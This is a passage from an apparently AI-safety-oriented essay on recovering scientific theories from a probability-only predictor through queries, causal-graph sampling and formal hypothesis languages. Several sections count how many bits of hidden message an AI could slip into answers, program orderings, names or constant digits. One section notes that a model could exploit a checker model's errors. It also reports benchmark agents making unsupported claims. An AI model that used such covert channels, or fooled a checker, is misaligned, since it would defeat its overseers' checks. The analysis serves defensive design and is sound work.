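The search for ten replacement parts would take almost 550 years because every query is about an outcome. A query about a hidden cause, such as overheating, can rule out trillions of combinations at once. On a more optimistic view of the probability-only interface, such queries are enough to recover whole theories. A program would run many narrow queries about the theory and assemble the answers into something a scientist can read, so communication would be slower but still possible.

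### Asking about outcomes or about hypotheses

Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only when every switch is in the right position. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. If a user asks "Will the lock open at this combination?", a no rules out only that combination, so finding the right one takes 1,048,575 queries in the worst case. It takes only 20 if the user instead asks, for each switch, "Is this switch up in the correct combination?"

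The larger number follows from a result in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) about finding one unknown string of bits. In the proof, an opponent who has not yet chosen the string answers no as long as at least two strings remain possible. Each no rules out at most one string and is consistent with all those that remain, so no strategy can guarantee success any sooner.

Angluin distinguishes several kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a case falls under an unknown rule. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is right. In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown rule determines which of two poker hands wins. For a membership query, the learner describes two hands and asks whether the first wins. For an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of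 equal value. The oracle would reject this rule and supply a counterexample, such as a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Angluin describes a learner with a list of N possible rules, who proposes a composite rule that classifies each case as most of the list does. A counterexample then refutes at least half the list, so the learner needs no more than log₂ N queries, or 19 for a million rules. A predictor can't supply counterexamples, because it returns only a number. But the user can ask it whether the correct rule is in the first half of the list, which Angluin's oracle does not answer. This also halves the list each time.

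Outcome queries can sometimes reveal a rule quickly. Suppose a drug works if and only if a patient has certain features, all from a list of 20. The user can ask about a patient who has every feature on the list except the first, then about one who has every feature except the second, and so on. Each answer shows whether the missing feature is necessary, so 20 queries reveal the whole rule. The lock is much harder because setting 19 switches correctly produces the same result as setting none correctly.

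Angluin also gives a practical reason to ask about general claims. To learn about tumours case by case, a program would have to produce a complete simulated X-ray with exactly the right features for each query. A question in words about a whole class of tumours may be easier to write.

### Scoring a list and cutting it in half

The simplest procedure is to score theories that people have already published. A doctor might list forty theories of the disease and ask for the probability that each is adequate, meaning that its predictions match the measurements to within a stated error. The doctor would then ask for the probability that none of them is adequate. If that probability is 0.05, the doctor can concentrate on the leading candidates. If it is 0.60, the list probably lacks something important, but the doctor doesn't learn what is missing.

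The forty scores don't have to add up to one, because more than one theory can be right. For example, one theory may claim that the gene drives the protein, and another that the protein drives the inflammation. If the doctor wants the scores to divide a single posterior among the theories, the theories must be mutually exclusive.

Scoring the 29,281 possible graphs of the disease one at a time might take almost that many queries. Halving the list takes at most 15, because 2^15 is 32,768. The program numbers the graphs and asks how likely the correct one is to be in the first half. It keeps the more probable half, splits it again, and continues until one graph remains.

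If one graph has more than half of the total probability, this method always finds it, since the group that contains that graph is the more probable one. Otherwise it can miss the most probable theory. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. The first two add up to 0.45 and the last two to 0.55, so the program keeps the last two and ends with the theory at 0.30. A better program keeps a record of every group and always splits the most probable one. It splits the 0.55 group into 0.30 and 0.25, then splits the 0.45 group into 0.40 and 0.05. It can then stop, because no remaining group has a higher probability than the theory at 0.40.

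Asking a scientific predictor about positions in a numbered list is odd, and its answers might be unreliable. It is more natural to ask about a feature that some of the remaining theories share, such as whether the gene directly affects the protein.

### One arrow at a time

Five quantities form 20 ordered pairs, so a program can rebuild the disease graph by asking 20 questions such as "Does the gene directly affect the protein?" A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and identifying one of 29,281 graphs takes 14.8 bits, so any yes-or-no procedure needs at least 15 questions to guarantee success.

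Asking about arrows can take more than 15 questions because the questions overlap. If the gene affects the protein, the ban on loops rules out the reverse arrow, so the program can skip that question. The program needs only ten questions when all ten pairs have an arrow and it happens to try the right direction first every time. When there are no arrows, it needs all 20, because it can't rule out a single arrow until it has asked about every one.

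The program never has to list the graphs, which matters more as their number grows. Ten quantities allow about 4.2 quintillion graphs, according to *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A computer listing a billion graphs per second would need more than a century to finish. Asking about every possible arrow takes 90 yes-or-no questions, and the minimum that could distinguish that many graphs is 62.

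Uncertainty creates a new problem. Suppose the evidence leaves only two graphs, each with a probability of one half:

gene → protein → inflammation

inflammation → protein → gene

If a program asks about each arrow separately, all four of these arrows get 0.5. A program that then tosses a coin for each link might choose gene → protein for one and inflammation → protein for the other. The resulting graph, gene → protein ← inflammation, has a probability of zero. This mistake is serious because the graph implies that the gene's activity and the inflammation are uncorrelated, whereas both real candidates imply that they are correlated. Tossing coins produces an impossible graph half the time, either this one or the one in which the protein affects both of the others.

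The program can avoid this by conditioning each query on the earlier answers. It asks how likely the gene is to affect the protein, gets 0.5 and tosses a coin. If the coin selects that arrow, the program adds the arrow to the context of the next query, and asks how likely the protein is to affect the inflammation given that the gene affects the protein. The answer is now 1, so the program gets the first of the two graphs. The method works because the probability of a whole graph is a product:

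P(graph) = P(answer 1) × P(answer 2 given answer 1) × P(answer 3 given answers 1 and 2) × ...

Each answer records whether one arrow is present. A run of 20 queries draws one graph, and the chance of drawing any particular graph is exactly its posterior probability. A hundred runs give the doctor a sample of the competing theories, roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Because the user's program makes the random draws, the predictor cannot choose between equally probable theories.

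### Reading out a theory bit by bit

A user can also recover a theory by asking for its text, without listing any theories or quantities. The user first chooses a notation, such as a programming language, and defines what makes a theory adequate. For example, an adequate theory of the disease might be a program that takes a patient's record and treatment and predicts the next month's inflammation to within 10% for 95% of patients. The user also adds a rule for ties, such as choosing the first program in alphabetical order, so that the shortest adequate theory is a definite string of bits.

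The program first queries the probability that the first bit of that string is 1. It records the more probable value, adds it to the context and queries the second bit in the same way, continuing until it reaches an agreed end marker. A theory of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes about 8,000 queries, or eight seconds at 1,000 queries a second.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar construction for ordinary text. Given the opening words of a passage, one can write a statement that is true if a particular word comes next, whatever follows it. A language model calculates the probabilities of these statements for all possible next words. They argue from this that a good predictor can express everything a language model can, though they have not tested this in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, 16 questions that each halve the remaining options would be enough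 to choose one, so an explanation of 500 such pieces would also take about 8,000 queries.

If the user asks what a scientist would write next, the answers will imitate scientists, including their mistakes. The user can instead ask about the next bit of the shortest adequate theory, a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone would write.

The method's main weakness is that the first query is already as hard as finding the theory. A predictor can't confidently predict the first bit unless it can work out the shortest adequate theory. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, and the search may be enormous even with a limit on the program's running time. If the predictor has not found the theory, the calibrated probability may be close to 0.5 for every bit, and the user gets a nearly random string. The method also assumes that an accurate predictor has a coherent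 theory to read out.

The shortest program may also be hard to read, with one-letter names and space-saving tricks. The user could require a glossary and plain names, but whether a program is "adequate" would then depend partly on human judgement, and the correct bits would be less definite.

### Directions that observation leaves open

If the predictor's data and prior leave the direction of an arrow open, more queries cannot settle it. Two graphs imply the same pattern of correlations if they link the same pairs of quantities and have the same collisions, which are places where two unlinked quantities both affect a third. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the groups of graphs that these patterns cannot distinguish. The 29,281 graphs on five quantities fall into 8,782 groups, an average of 3.3 graphs per group. About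 30% of the groups contain a single graph, so observation alone can identify only about 2,600 of the graphs. The graphs that link every pair form one group of 120.

The chain from gene to protein to inflammation is one of three graphs that fit observational data equally well. If the predictor has only observational data and gives the three graphs equal priors, it should assign each a probability of one third. Asking about the direction of each arrow separately would then return only probabilities of one third or two thirds.

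An experiment can show which of two correlated quantities affects the other, because randomising one of them removes the influence of everything that normally affects it. Suppose doctors set the protein level at random. If inflammation still varies with the protein, the protein affects the inflammation. If the correlation disappears, either the inflammation affects the protein or neither affects the other, and the doctors can't tell which from this experiment.

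Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments a full graph requires in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection effects, and that each experiment reveals the true pattern of correlations. If each experiment can randomise only one of N quantities, N − 1 experiments are enough and may all be necessary, which makes four for the disease. If an experiment can randomise any number of quantities independently, the number falls to log₂ N, rounded down, plus one, or three for the disease.

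The first experiment could randomise the protein and organ function, the second inflammation and organ function, and the third scarring alone. For every pair of quantities, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of them, which tests for an arrow in one direction. Another experiment either randomises only the other one, which tests the reverse direction, or randomises neither, which shows whether they are linked.

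Observation can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) conjectured that once the group is known, the number needed in the worst case depends only on the size of the largest set of quantities in which every pair has a link of unknown direction. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (2012) proved this and gave the number as the base-2 logarithm of that size, rounded up. The largest such set in the chain has two members, so one experiment is enough, and randomising the protein would settle the direction of both arrows.

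These are numbers of experiments, and each experiment would take many queries if a full pattern of correlations had to be read through a probability-only interface. Doctors cannot set organ function at random in real patients, though they can ask the predictor what would happen if they did. The answer may reveal a causal direction that the predictor has inferred from biology or past trials, but it adds no new evidence.

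### Graphs built from language models' answers

Researchers have tried this kind of questioning on language models, which can answer in words as well as numbers. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which reports early work with GPT-4, compared two ways to obtain a causal graph by giving the model descriptions of the variables. The pairwise method asks which variable in each pair causes the other, if either does. The breadth-first method first asks which variables have no causes among the rest. It then takes one variable at a time, shows the model the graph so far and asks for every variable that this one causes.

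On a standard graph of lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows, the pairwise method takes 28 questions and the breadth-first method takes nine. Jiralerspong and colleagues compared the methods by F score, which is 1 for a method that finds every arrow and adds no false ones. The pairwise method scored 0.50 and the breadth-first method 0.93. Both found seven of the eight arrows, but the pairwise method added 13 false ones and the breadth-first method added none. On a graph with 20 variables, however, both scored 0.46.

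The largest graph had 221 variables. Asking about every pair would have taken 24,310 questions, which the team considered impractical. The breadth-first method scored 0.35 on this graph, while the best statistical method scored 0.08. Even when given the existing graph, GPT-4 often proposed arrows that would have closed a loop, and the program had to reject them.

A probability-only predictor cannot output a list of names, so a breadth-first question about one of the 221 variables would become 220 separate queries. The whole graph would take 48,620 queries, which a predictor answering 1,000 a second would finish in under a minute. The number of queries matters a lot when each one requires a slow or expensive language model, but accuracy matters more when the predictor is fast.

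Later work tries to ask fewer questions and make better use of the answers. *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?* (2025) adds samples of real data to both pairwise and breadth-first prompts. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) argues that breadth-first questioning still wastes many queries on uninformative pairs, and that a program should choose its questions as it goes. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) describes a system that queries a language model only when the other evidence is nearly balanced. The system used 237 queries across its benchmarks, 84% fewer than the 1,483 needed to ask about every pair.

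Other systems repair contradictory answers. *CauTion* (2026) uses separate questions for whether an arrow exists and which way it points. If the result contains a loop, the program prompts the language model with the loop and the doubtful arrows to choose which to reverse or delete. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) builds on a method that ranks statements by credibility and drops the weakest until the rest are consistent. A predictor's user could similarly drop the answers closest to 0.5 first.

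High scores on well-known causal graphs are weak evidence that a model can work out causes for itself. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) notes that language models answer pairwise questions well above chance, but do so by drawing on knowledge from training rather than inferring from data. The standard graphs may have been in the training text. This matters less to someone who only wants to extract what a model learned in training, but a new disease has no published graph for the model to have learned.

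In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), language-model agents chose their own experiments, within a budget, to discover a graph. The best agent's F score was 31.7%, compared with 42.7% for a classical statistical method and 23.6% for a random baseline. The agents tended to include too many arrows in their graphs, while the statistical method included too few. The agents had to find the theory as well as state it, so the test doesn't show how well questioning would work on a predictor that had already found one.

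*Iterative Causal Discovery* (Uehara, 2026) examines the opposite extreme, where every answer is correct. An expert first names all the variables that cause others, then lists the direct effects of each in answer to a separate question. With a simulated expert that looked up its answers in the true graph, this method recovered all 46 arrows of a 37-variable medical graph in 27 questions. But each list of effects can carry up to 36 bits, so with yes-or-no answers the 26 questions about effects alone would become 936.

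Uehara's method also labels each link to show whether the data determined its direction or what question an expert would need to answer to determine it. On a dataset of 11 signalling molecules in cells, the data alone determined the direction of 5 of 19 links. A user of a predictor could likewise ask only about the links whose direction is still unclear from other evidence.

### Errors and missing concepts

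Rebuilding a theory from queries requires many correct answers at once. If a program has a 95% chance of being right about each of a graph's 20 arrows, and the errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of getting the whole graph right. Reading out a text of 8,000 bits is far more fragile. Even with a 99.9% chance of getting each bit right, the chance of a perfect text is about 1 in 3,000. Angluin et al. point out that many query-learning algorithms are guaranteed to work only when every answer is correct, and that their performance may not decline gracefully when some answers are wrong or missing.

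Repeated questions can help if the errors are independent. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-by-Step Causality*, put a series of yes-or-no questions about each pair of variables to a panel of language-model "experts" and take a majority vote on each. They prove that

P(correct relation) ≥ 1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²)

where M is the number of questions about the pair, m is the number of experts who answer each question, and α is the highest error rate of any expert. With four questions and an error rate of 30%, the panel needs 55 experts to guarantee a 95% chance of getting one pair right. That is 220 answers for one pair, and 2,200 for the ten pairs in the disease example.

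This guarantee probably doesn't carry over to a single predictor. The proof requires the experts' errors to be independent, but the experts are language models with different instructions and may share mistakes. A stateless predictor with fixed outputs always gives the same answer to the same query, so a vote among its answers changes nothing. Rewording the query can produce different answers, but the same gap in the data may affect all of them.

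Inconsistency is easier to detect than a shared error. A user can calculate the probability of two arrows together in both orders and compare the results. If the predictor gives 0.5 to the first arrow and 1.0 to the second given the first, the joint probability is 0.50. If it gives 0.6 to the second and 0.9 to the first given the second, the joint probability is 0.54. At least one of those four numbers is wrong, and a program that samples graphs in one order will get a different mixture of theories from a program that uses the other order.

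Each conditioning step also makes the context less probable. Suppose the posterior over graphs of ten quantities is spread so widely that no graph has a probability above one in a million. By the last few arrows, the context describes nearly the whole graph and may have a probability of only a few in a million. A predictor that rejects very improbable contexts, as Bengio and colleagues propose, might stop answering before the graph is finished.

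A finished theory is easier to check than its pieces. A user can run it on random cases and compare its predictions with the predictor's. If the two disagree in more than 1% of cases, there is less than a 5% chance that 299 random cases will show no disagreement. Angluin recommends a similar test when an expert cannot reliably judge a complete rule. Random testing can still miss rare but important cases, and the false theory that no combination opens the 20-switch lock would almost certainly pass.

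Correct answers may also describe the wrong quantities. The doctors whose test cannot tell two proteins apart could get a correct answer about every arrow in their graph and still have one protein where there should be two.

A user can sometimes detect a missing concept without naming it. Ding and colleagues include a question about whether a hidden common cause affects both variables in a pair. A doctor could ask whether some unmeasured quantity affects both the protein and the inflammation, and a probability of 0.9 would be a good reason to look for one. Reading out a program bit by bit could reveal more, because the program might contain a variable that no scientist has thought of. The doctor would see how that variable behaves in the equations, but would still have to work out what it corresponds to in the body.

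### Many narrow answers make a wide one

The more completely these procedures succeed, the less narrow the interface is. If each answer can carry B bits, k answers can carry k × B bits. A whole-percent answer can carry about 6.7 bits, so 20 answers can carry 133 bits and 8,000 can carry about 53,000, as much as a text of 6,700 characters.

One answer can give a user much more information than a yes or no. Suppose the 29,281 graphs are on a numbered list and the predictor is certain that number 20,000 is correct. The user asks for the probability that a random whole number from 1 to 29,281 is no larger than the correct graph's number. The answer is 20,000 divided by 29,281, or about 0.683. Rounded to 68%, it narrows the list to about 293 graphs. A second such query narrows those to about three, and a third identifies the graph. With answers precise to 15 bits, one query would be enough.

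Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that harmless messages can add up to a harmful one. This applies here only if the predictor has some freedom to choose its answers. With a tolerance of eight percentage points, the choice of each answer can convey about 4 bits, so 8,000 answers can convey more than 32,000 bits.

The user's program can remove most of this free choice. It could count a probability above 0.9 as a yes, one below 0.1 as a no, and anything else as unsettled. An error of eight percentage points could then make a settled answer unsettled, or the reverse, but it could not turn a no into a yes. However, the program would leave unsettled many arrows on which the predictor has useful but inconclusive evidence.

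Bengio and colleagues count the lack of memory between queries as a further protection, because it hinders any strategy that depends on tracking earlier answers. Conditioning weakens that protection because the program writes the earlier answers into the context of each new query to avoid impossible graphs, which gives the predictor the record it would otherwise lack.

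## The view that theories should be stated in a formal language

A user who reads out a theory through thousands of narrow queries eventually gets a program, an equation or a graph. It would be simpler to let the AI output the whole theory at once, as long as it uses a hypothesis language, a formal notation with fixed rules. A checking program can then reject any output that breaks the rules, including comments, advice and arguments. People can run whatever passes and test its predictions, even if they don't trust the system that wrote it.

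Under this compromise, the AI no longer outputs only probabilities. An equation of 20 symbols, each from a set of 32, can carry 100 bits, about as much as 15 probabilities given in whole percents. The case for it is that a formal theory is easier to test than prose and leaves the AI less freedom in what it outputs.

### Graphs, equations and programs

A causal graph implies a formula for the probability of any set of measurements, with one factor for each quantity given its direct causes. For the chain gene → protein → inflammation, the formula is

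P(gene) × P(protein given gene) × P(inflammation given protein)

The graph does not show how strong each effect is. To predict a patient's inflammation, someone also has to supply the mechanisms, such as how much inflammation falls for each unit of protein.

An equation includes the mechanism. For example, in the altered law of gravity F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r^1.5, the force falls more slowly with distance than in Newton's law. A computer stores the equation as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operators where the branches meet. It calculates the force by working from the tips to the root.

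Programs are even more general, because they can contain conditions, loops and random numbers. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a causal model is a program that takes the name of any variable and returns the function that determines that variable from its causes and random noise. The model is also a statement that all of those functions are correct, so the predictor can assign it a probability like any other statement.

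### What a machine can check

The most obvious check is to run the theory on data the AI has not seen. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores explicit models this way, by how well they forecast the results of interventions held back from the search.

Even this simple check can go wrong. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) re-examined 576 attempts by language models to find hidden physical laws. One submitted law gave predictions for only 770 of the 4,259 test cases that had an answer, yet received a normal-looking error score because the scoring code ignored the missing predictions. In all, 14 submissions had finite scores that hid missing predictions. Counting each missing prediction as a failure fixes this problem.

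The second check is length, which guards against theories that merely store the data. A program could fit the records of 10,000 patients perfectly by listing them all, but it would be very long. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable. It can make up for this by assigning probabilities about 15% higher, on average, to the results of 100 patients.

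A user can also compare the theory with the predictor's own probabilities, provided those probabilities assume that the theory is true. In the disease example, theory A gives the drug a 0.9 probability of working, while the predictor gives 0.70. These figures are consistent because the predictor's is an average over theories A and B. The user should compare the 0.9 with the predictor's probability that the drug works if theory A is true. If that probability is 0.6, either the predictor or the program that states theory A contains a mistake.

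### Sampling causal graphs

If several theories remain probable, an AI that outputs only one of them hides the others. A sampler avoids this by drawing theories at random in proportion to their posterior probability. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) presents DAG-GFlowNet, an early sampler for causal graphs.

DAG-GFlowNet starts with no arrows. At each step, a neural network either stops or adds one arrow, and a filter blocks any arrow that would close a loop. This resembles asking a predictor about one arrow at a time, except that the network learns the probabilities of the steps directly. Every graph G has a reward R(G), which is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if G were correct. Training adjusts the network until the following equation holds for every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more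 arrow:

R(G′) × P(step back from G′ to G) × P(stop at G) = R(G) × P(step from G to G′) × P(stop at G′)

If this condition holds everywhere, the network produces each graph with a probability proportional to its reward, which is exactly its posterior probability. The probability of stepping back is fixed in advance. Without it, the sampler would favour graphs with many arrows, because they can be built in more orders (24 for a graph with four arrows).

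Suppose there are only two quantities, the protein and inflammation. The reward is 1 for no arrow, 6 for an arrow from the protein to inflammation, and 3 for the reverse arrow. The rewards add up to 10, so a correct sampler stops immediately with probability 0.1, adds the first arrow with probability 0.6 and adds the second with probability 0.3. For the first arrow, the left side of the equation is 6 × 1 × 0.1 and the right side is 1 × 0.6 × 1, so both are 0.6.

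The equation uses only the ratio of two rewards, so the network never has to add up the rewards of all possible graphs. Calculating the ratio also takes little computation, because a new arrow changes only the factor for the quantity it points to. This makes larger problems feasible. With twenty quantities, there are about 10^72 possible graphs, far too many to list.

With five quantities, Deleu and colleagues could compare the sampler with the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs. In tests on 20 random graphs, with 100 data points each, the sampler's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched the exact ones. The sampler was competitive with the other methods they tested in simulations with 20 quantities, and they also ran it with 50.

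The results on real data were much weaker. The team used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with one that biologists had accepted. They calculated the chance that the sampler ranked a true arrow above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.541 for DAG-GFlowNet, and between 0.479 and 0.548 for the six other methods. The accepted graph may be wrong, but these samples would not have told a biologist much. With 5,400 measurements that included experiments on the cells, the score rose to 0.700. The exact posterior scored 0.816 on the same task, so the sampler was losing information in the data. Deleu and colleagues also report that the method may run into difficulties with larger datasets.

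Later versions produce more complete theories. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) adds the mechanisms to the graph, and *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) uses a single network to sample the graph and its numerical parameters together.

As with arrow-by-arrow queries, the user's own program can supply the random numbers, which then determine the graph that a perfectly trained network outputs. The user can also check the draws against the predictor. If the predictor gives a graph a probability of 0.30, that graph should appear about 300 times in 1,000 draws. A count of 400 would be much too high to be due to chance, so either the sampler or the predictor would have to be wrong.

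### Searching for equations

When looking for equations, researchers mostly search for one good law instead of sampling from a posterior. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this. It alters 12 known physical laws to make 108 new ones, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a textbook. Each law appears in three settings of increasing complexity, which gives 324 tasks. In each task, an AI agent chooses experiments, sees the results and submits an equation.

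Mandve and Fernando divide this search between a language model and ordinary code. The code first varies one input at a time. If doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by 2.83, the code infers an exponent of −1.5, because 2^1.5 is 2.83. The language model then proposes up to five equations, and the code chooses further measurements where those equations disagree most. The model then starts afresh with only the measurements and any draft law, and writes the final equation. A user could run the same search without a laboratory by asking a predictor what each experiment would show.

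In tests on medium-difficulty NewtonBench tasks with GPT-4.1, by then an old model, the average number of measurements fell from 43.0 to 8.9 and the average error from 0.626 to 0.149. The share of laws the system recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. Choosing the measurements at random worked about as well. Mandve and Fernando conclude that numerical checks can't certify that an unknown law has the correct form.

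Zheng and colleagues had already found the same gap between accurate predictions and correct laws. The best model they tested in 2025, GPT-5, recovered 75.9% of the laws overall and 40.3% in the hardest setting. When they added a tiny amount of random noise (a level of 0.0001) to the measurements, the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, fell by 12–16%. As they increased the noise further, GPT-5-mini recovered fewer laws, but its equations predicted about as accurately as before, so a user who looked only at the predictions would not have noticed that more of the laws were wrong.

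Newer small models have almost matched GPT-5's overall score. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, gave agents a running record of their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. With this record, the best of three small models recovered 72.1% of the laws, but only 16.7% in the hardest setting. Without it, another of the models made claims that its own data did not support in 25.1% of attempts, and kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it in 15.7%. These mistakes are a good reason to want formal output, because a user can test the final equation without relying on the agent's account of how it got there.

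### Accurate formulas and correct laws

The strongest result for prediction concerns scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well an AI model will perform when trained at a larger scale. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 experiments and set seven tasks. Their system, SLDAgent, evolves a formula and its constants together. On all seven tasks, its laws extrapolated more accurately than the established human-derived laws. Extrapolation is a demanding test of fit, and people can use and study the resulting formulas. But nobody knows the true scaling laws, so the test can't show whether SLDAgent found the right form.

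Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction and form separately in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, using 118 problems from current research. In the first test, AI agents had to find laws in real data. A score of 50 means a law predicts as well as the best published formula, and GPT-6 had the highest average, 51.3. In the second test, the team added new terms to a published formula and let the agents experiment on a simulation of the modified formula. Here 50 means an agent found only the published part, and 100 means it found everything. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7.

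Good predictions were a poor sign that a law made scientific sense. Huang and colleagues also scored each law on whether it respected known constraints, such as staying positive where a negative value would be impossible. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also the more valid one in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Formal output has the advantage that people can check some of these constraints by running the formula, but somebody has to know the constraints and write them down first.

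Even a working program may not teach people much. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to investigate 26 unsolved or partly solved scientific problems and submit both a program and a written account of the mechanism. GPT 6 Astra scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy, almost the same as the 48.8% for mechanisms found by human scientists. Two AI judges checked which of 306 scientific insights the mechanisms supported. The human mechanisms supported 69.7% of them, compared with 42.4% for Claude Fable 5.1's and 29.4% for GPT 6 Astra's. The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers drew part of the list from insights that human scientists had already published. That advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the agents' mechanisms also often broke basic scientific constraints. GPT 6 Astra did best at meeting these constraints but still failed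 on 10 of the 26 problems.

A poor result may mean that the AI is bad at finding theories or that the data do not contain the answer. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) separates these explanations by keeping the hidden law the same and changing only what the agent can observe. In one version, the observations provably cannot identify the law, so an agent that confidently submits an answer is guessing.

### One theory, many programs

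The same theory can be written in many ways in a formal language. The factors in the altered law of gravity can come in any order, and a programmer could calculate 1/r^1.5 as r^−1.5 or as 1/(r × √r). All of these versions make the same predictions, so they fit any data equally well. The AI is therefore still free to choose among them, although using a predictor was supposed to eliminate that freedom.

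A program that passes every test can still leave the AI about 160 bits of free choice, enough for a message of 20 characters. For example, if the program contains ten definitions that do not depend on one another, the AI can list them in 3,628,800 orders, which gives 21.8 bits. Choosing each of the ten names from 1,000 possibilities adds about 100 bits. If the data determine a constant to three digits and the AI writes fifteen, the last twelve digits add about 40 more.

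Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many different programs can implement the same causal model. They also describe two causal models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. No experiment could tell these models apart, because nobody can change an object's mass in kilograms without changing its mass in pounds.

Probabilities are also distorted when some theories can be written as more equivalent programs than others. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but the language has six equally short programs for the first and only two for the second. A sampler that weights each program by its length and fit will draw the first theory three times as often as the second. To correct this, the sampler has to identify which programs are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues say that their system would have to learn to do this,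 because program equivalence can be subtle.

Changing the form of a law can also make it harder to find. Some of the 239 problems in the test set *LLM-SRBench* use familiar physical laws rewritten in unfamiliar ways, so that language models could not recall them, and others use invented laws. The best system at the time found the correct form in only 31.5% of the problems.

### Normal forms and the shortest program

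The easiest remedy is to take the choices away from the AI. The user can supply the variable names, allow only one unit for each quantity and round every constant to the digits that the data support. In the example above, this removes about 140 of the 160 bits and prevents the problem with kilograms and pounds. A list of variables can still contain less obvious duplicates. If it includes height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, any two of them determine the third, and several graphs will again be impossible to tell apart.

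A normal form is a standard version of a theory that a program can produce from any equivalent version. Polynomials are a simple example, since a program can put them in normal form by multiplying out the brackets, combining like terms and sorting them by power. If the user sees only the normal form, the AI's choice among equivalent versions doesn't affect what the user sees.

Causal graphs have normal forms too. A sorted list of arrows describes each graph in exactly one way. Graphs that observational data cannot distinguish share a normal form, which statisticians call an essential graph. It keeps the arrows that the data determine and shows the other links without arrowheads. The chain from gene to protein to inflammation becomes gene — protein — inflammation, and the AI no longer has to pick one of three ways to direct the links. Deleu and colleagues suggest that a future version of their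 sampler could work with essential graphs directly.

No method can convert every set of equivalent equations or programs to the same form. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two formulas are equal if they may combine ordinary arithmetic with sines, exponentials and absolute values. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is at least as hard as deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can always do. A converter can still sort definitions, delete unused code and simplify arithmetic, but it will leave some equivalent programs in different forms.

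In practice, researchers often ask a language model whether two equations are equivalent. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) counts two laws as the same if they differ only in algebraic form, fitted constants or variable names, and leaves the decision to a language model. Zheng and colleagues do much the same because rule-based checks often fail on complicated algebra, and their model agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. That is accurate enough to score a benchmark but less suitable for a safety check, because the user then has to trust a second language model, and the first could look for cases the second gets wrong.

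A stricter rule would leave the AI no free choice by requiring the shortest adequate program, with ties broken alphabetically as in the bit-by-bit method. But nobody can confirm in general that a program is the shortest, because that requires ruling out every shorter program, including some that may run forever.

In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin developed an argument that shows why no checker can solve this. Suppose a reliable checker could certify the shortest program for any output. Somebody could then write a search program that looks for a certified program more than a million bits long, runs it and prints its output. The search program, including the checker, might be only 100,000 bits long. It would produce the same output as the program it found, so that program would not be the shortest, and the checker would have been wrong to certify it. A reliable checker can therefore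 certify only a limited number of programs, however long it runs.

A limit on running time removes this obstacle, because a computer can run every shorter program until it finishes or reaches the limit. This is practical only for very short theories. If each symbol takes 4 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of ten symbols, and a computer that tests a billion per second needs 18 minutes to try them all. Fifteen symbols would take more than 36 years, and a page of code would take far longer. The altered law of gravity has nine symbols, counting each constant as one, so a computer could certify it.

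The user can still limit the damage. If the AI's program is 200 bits longer than the shortest equivalent one, it may contain roughly 200 bits of free choice, and each shortening that somebody finds removes some of it. The user could also ask the predictor how likely it is that a shorter adequate program exists, since that is either true or false. An answer of 0.02 would reassure only a user who already trusts the predictor on difficult mathematical questions.

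Even a perfect method for finding the shortest program would hide uncertainty. If two theories fit equally well and one is a single bit shorter, the prior favours the shorter one by only two to one. The method would output the shorter theory every time, whereas a sampler would also show the user the longer one, which has a one-in-three chance of being right.

### Meanings, length and vocabulary

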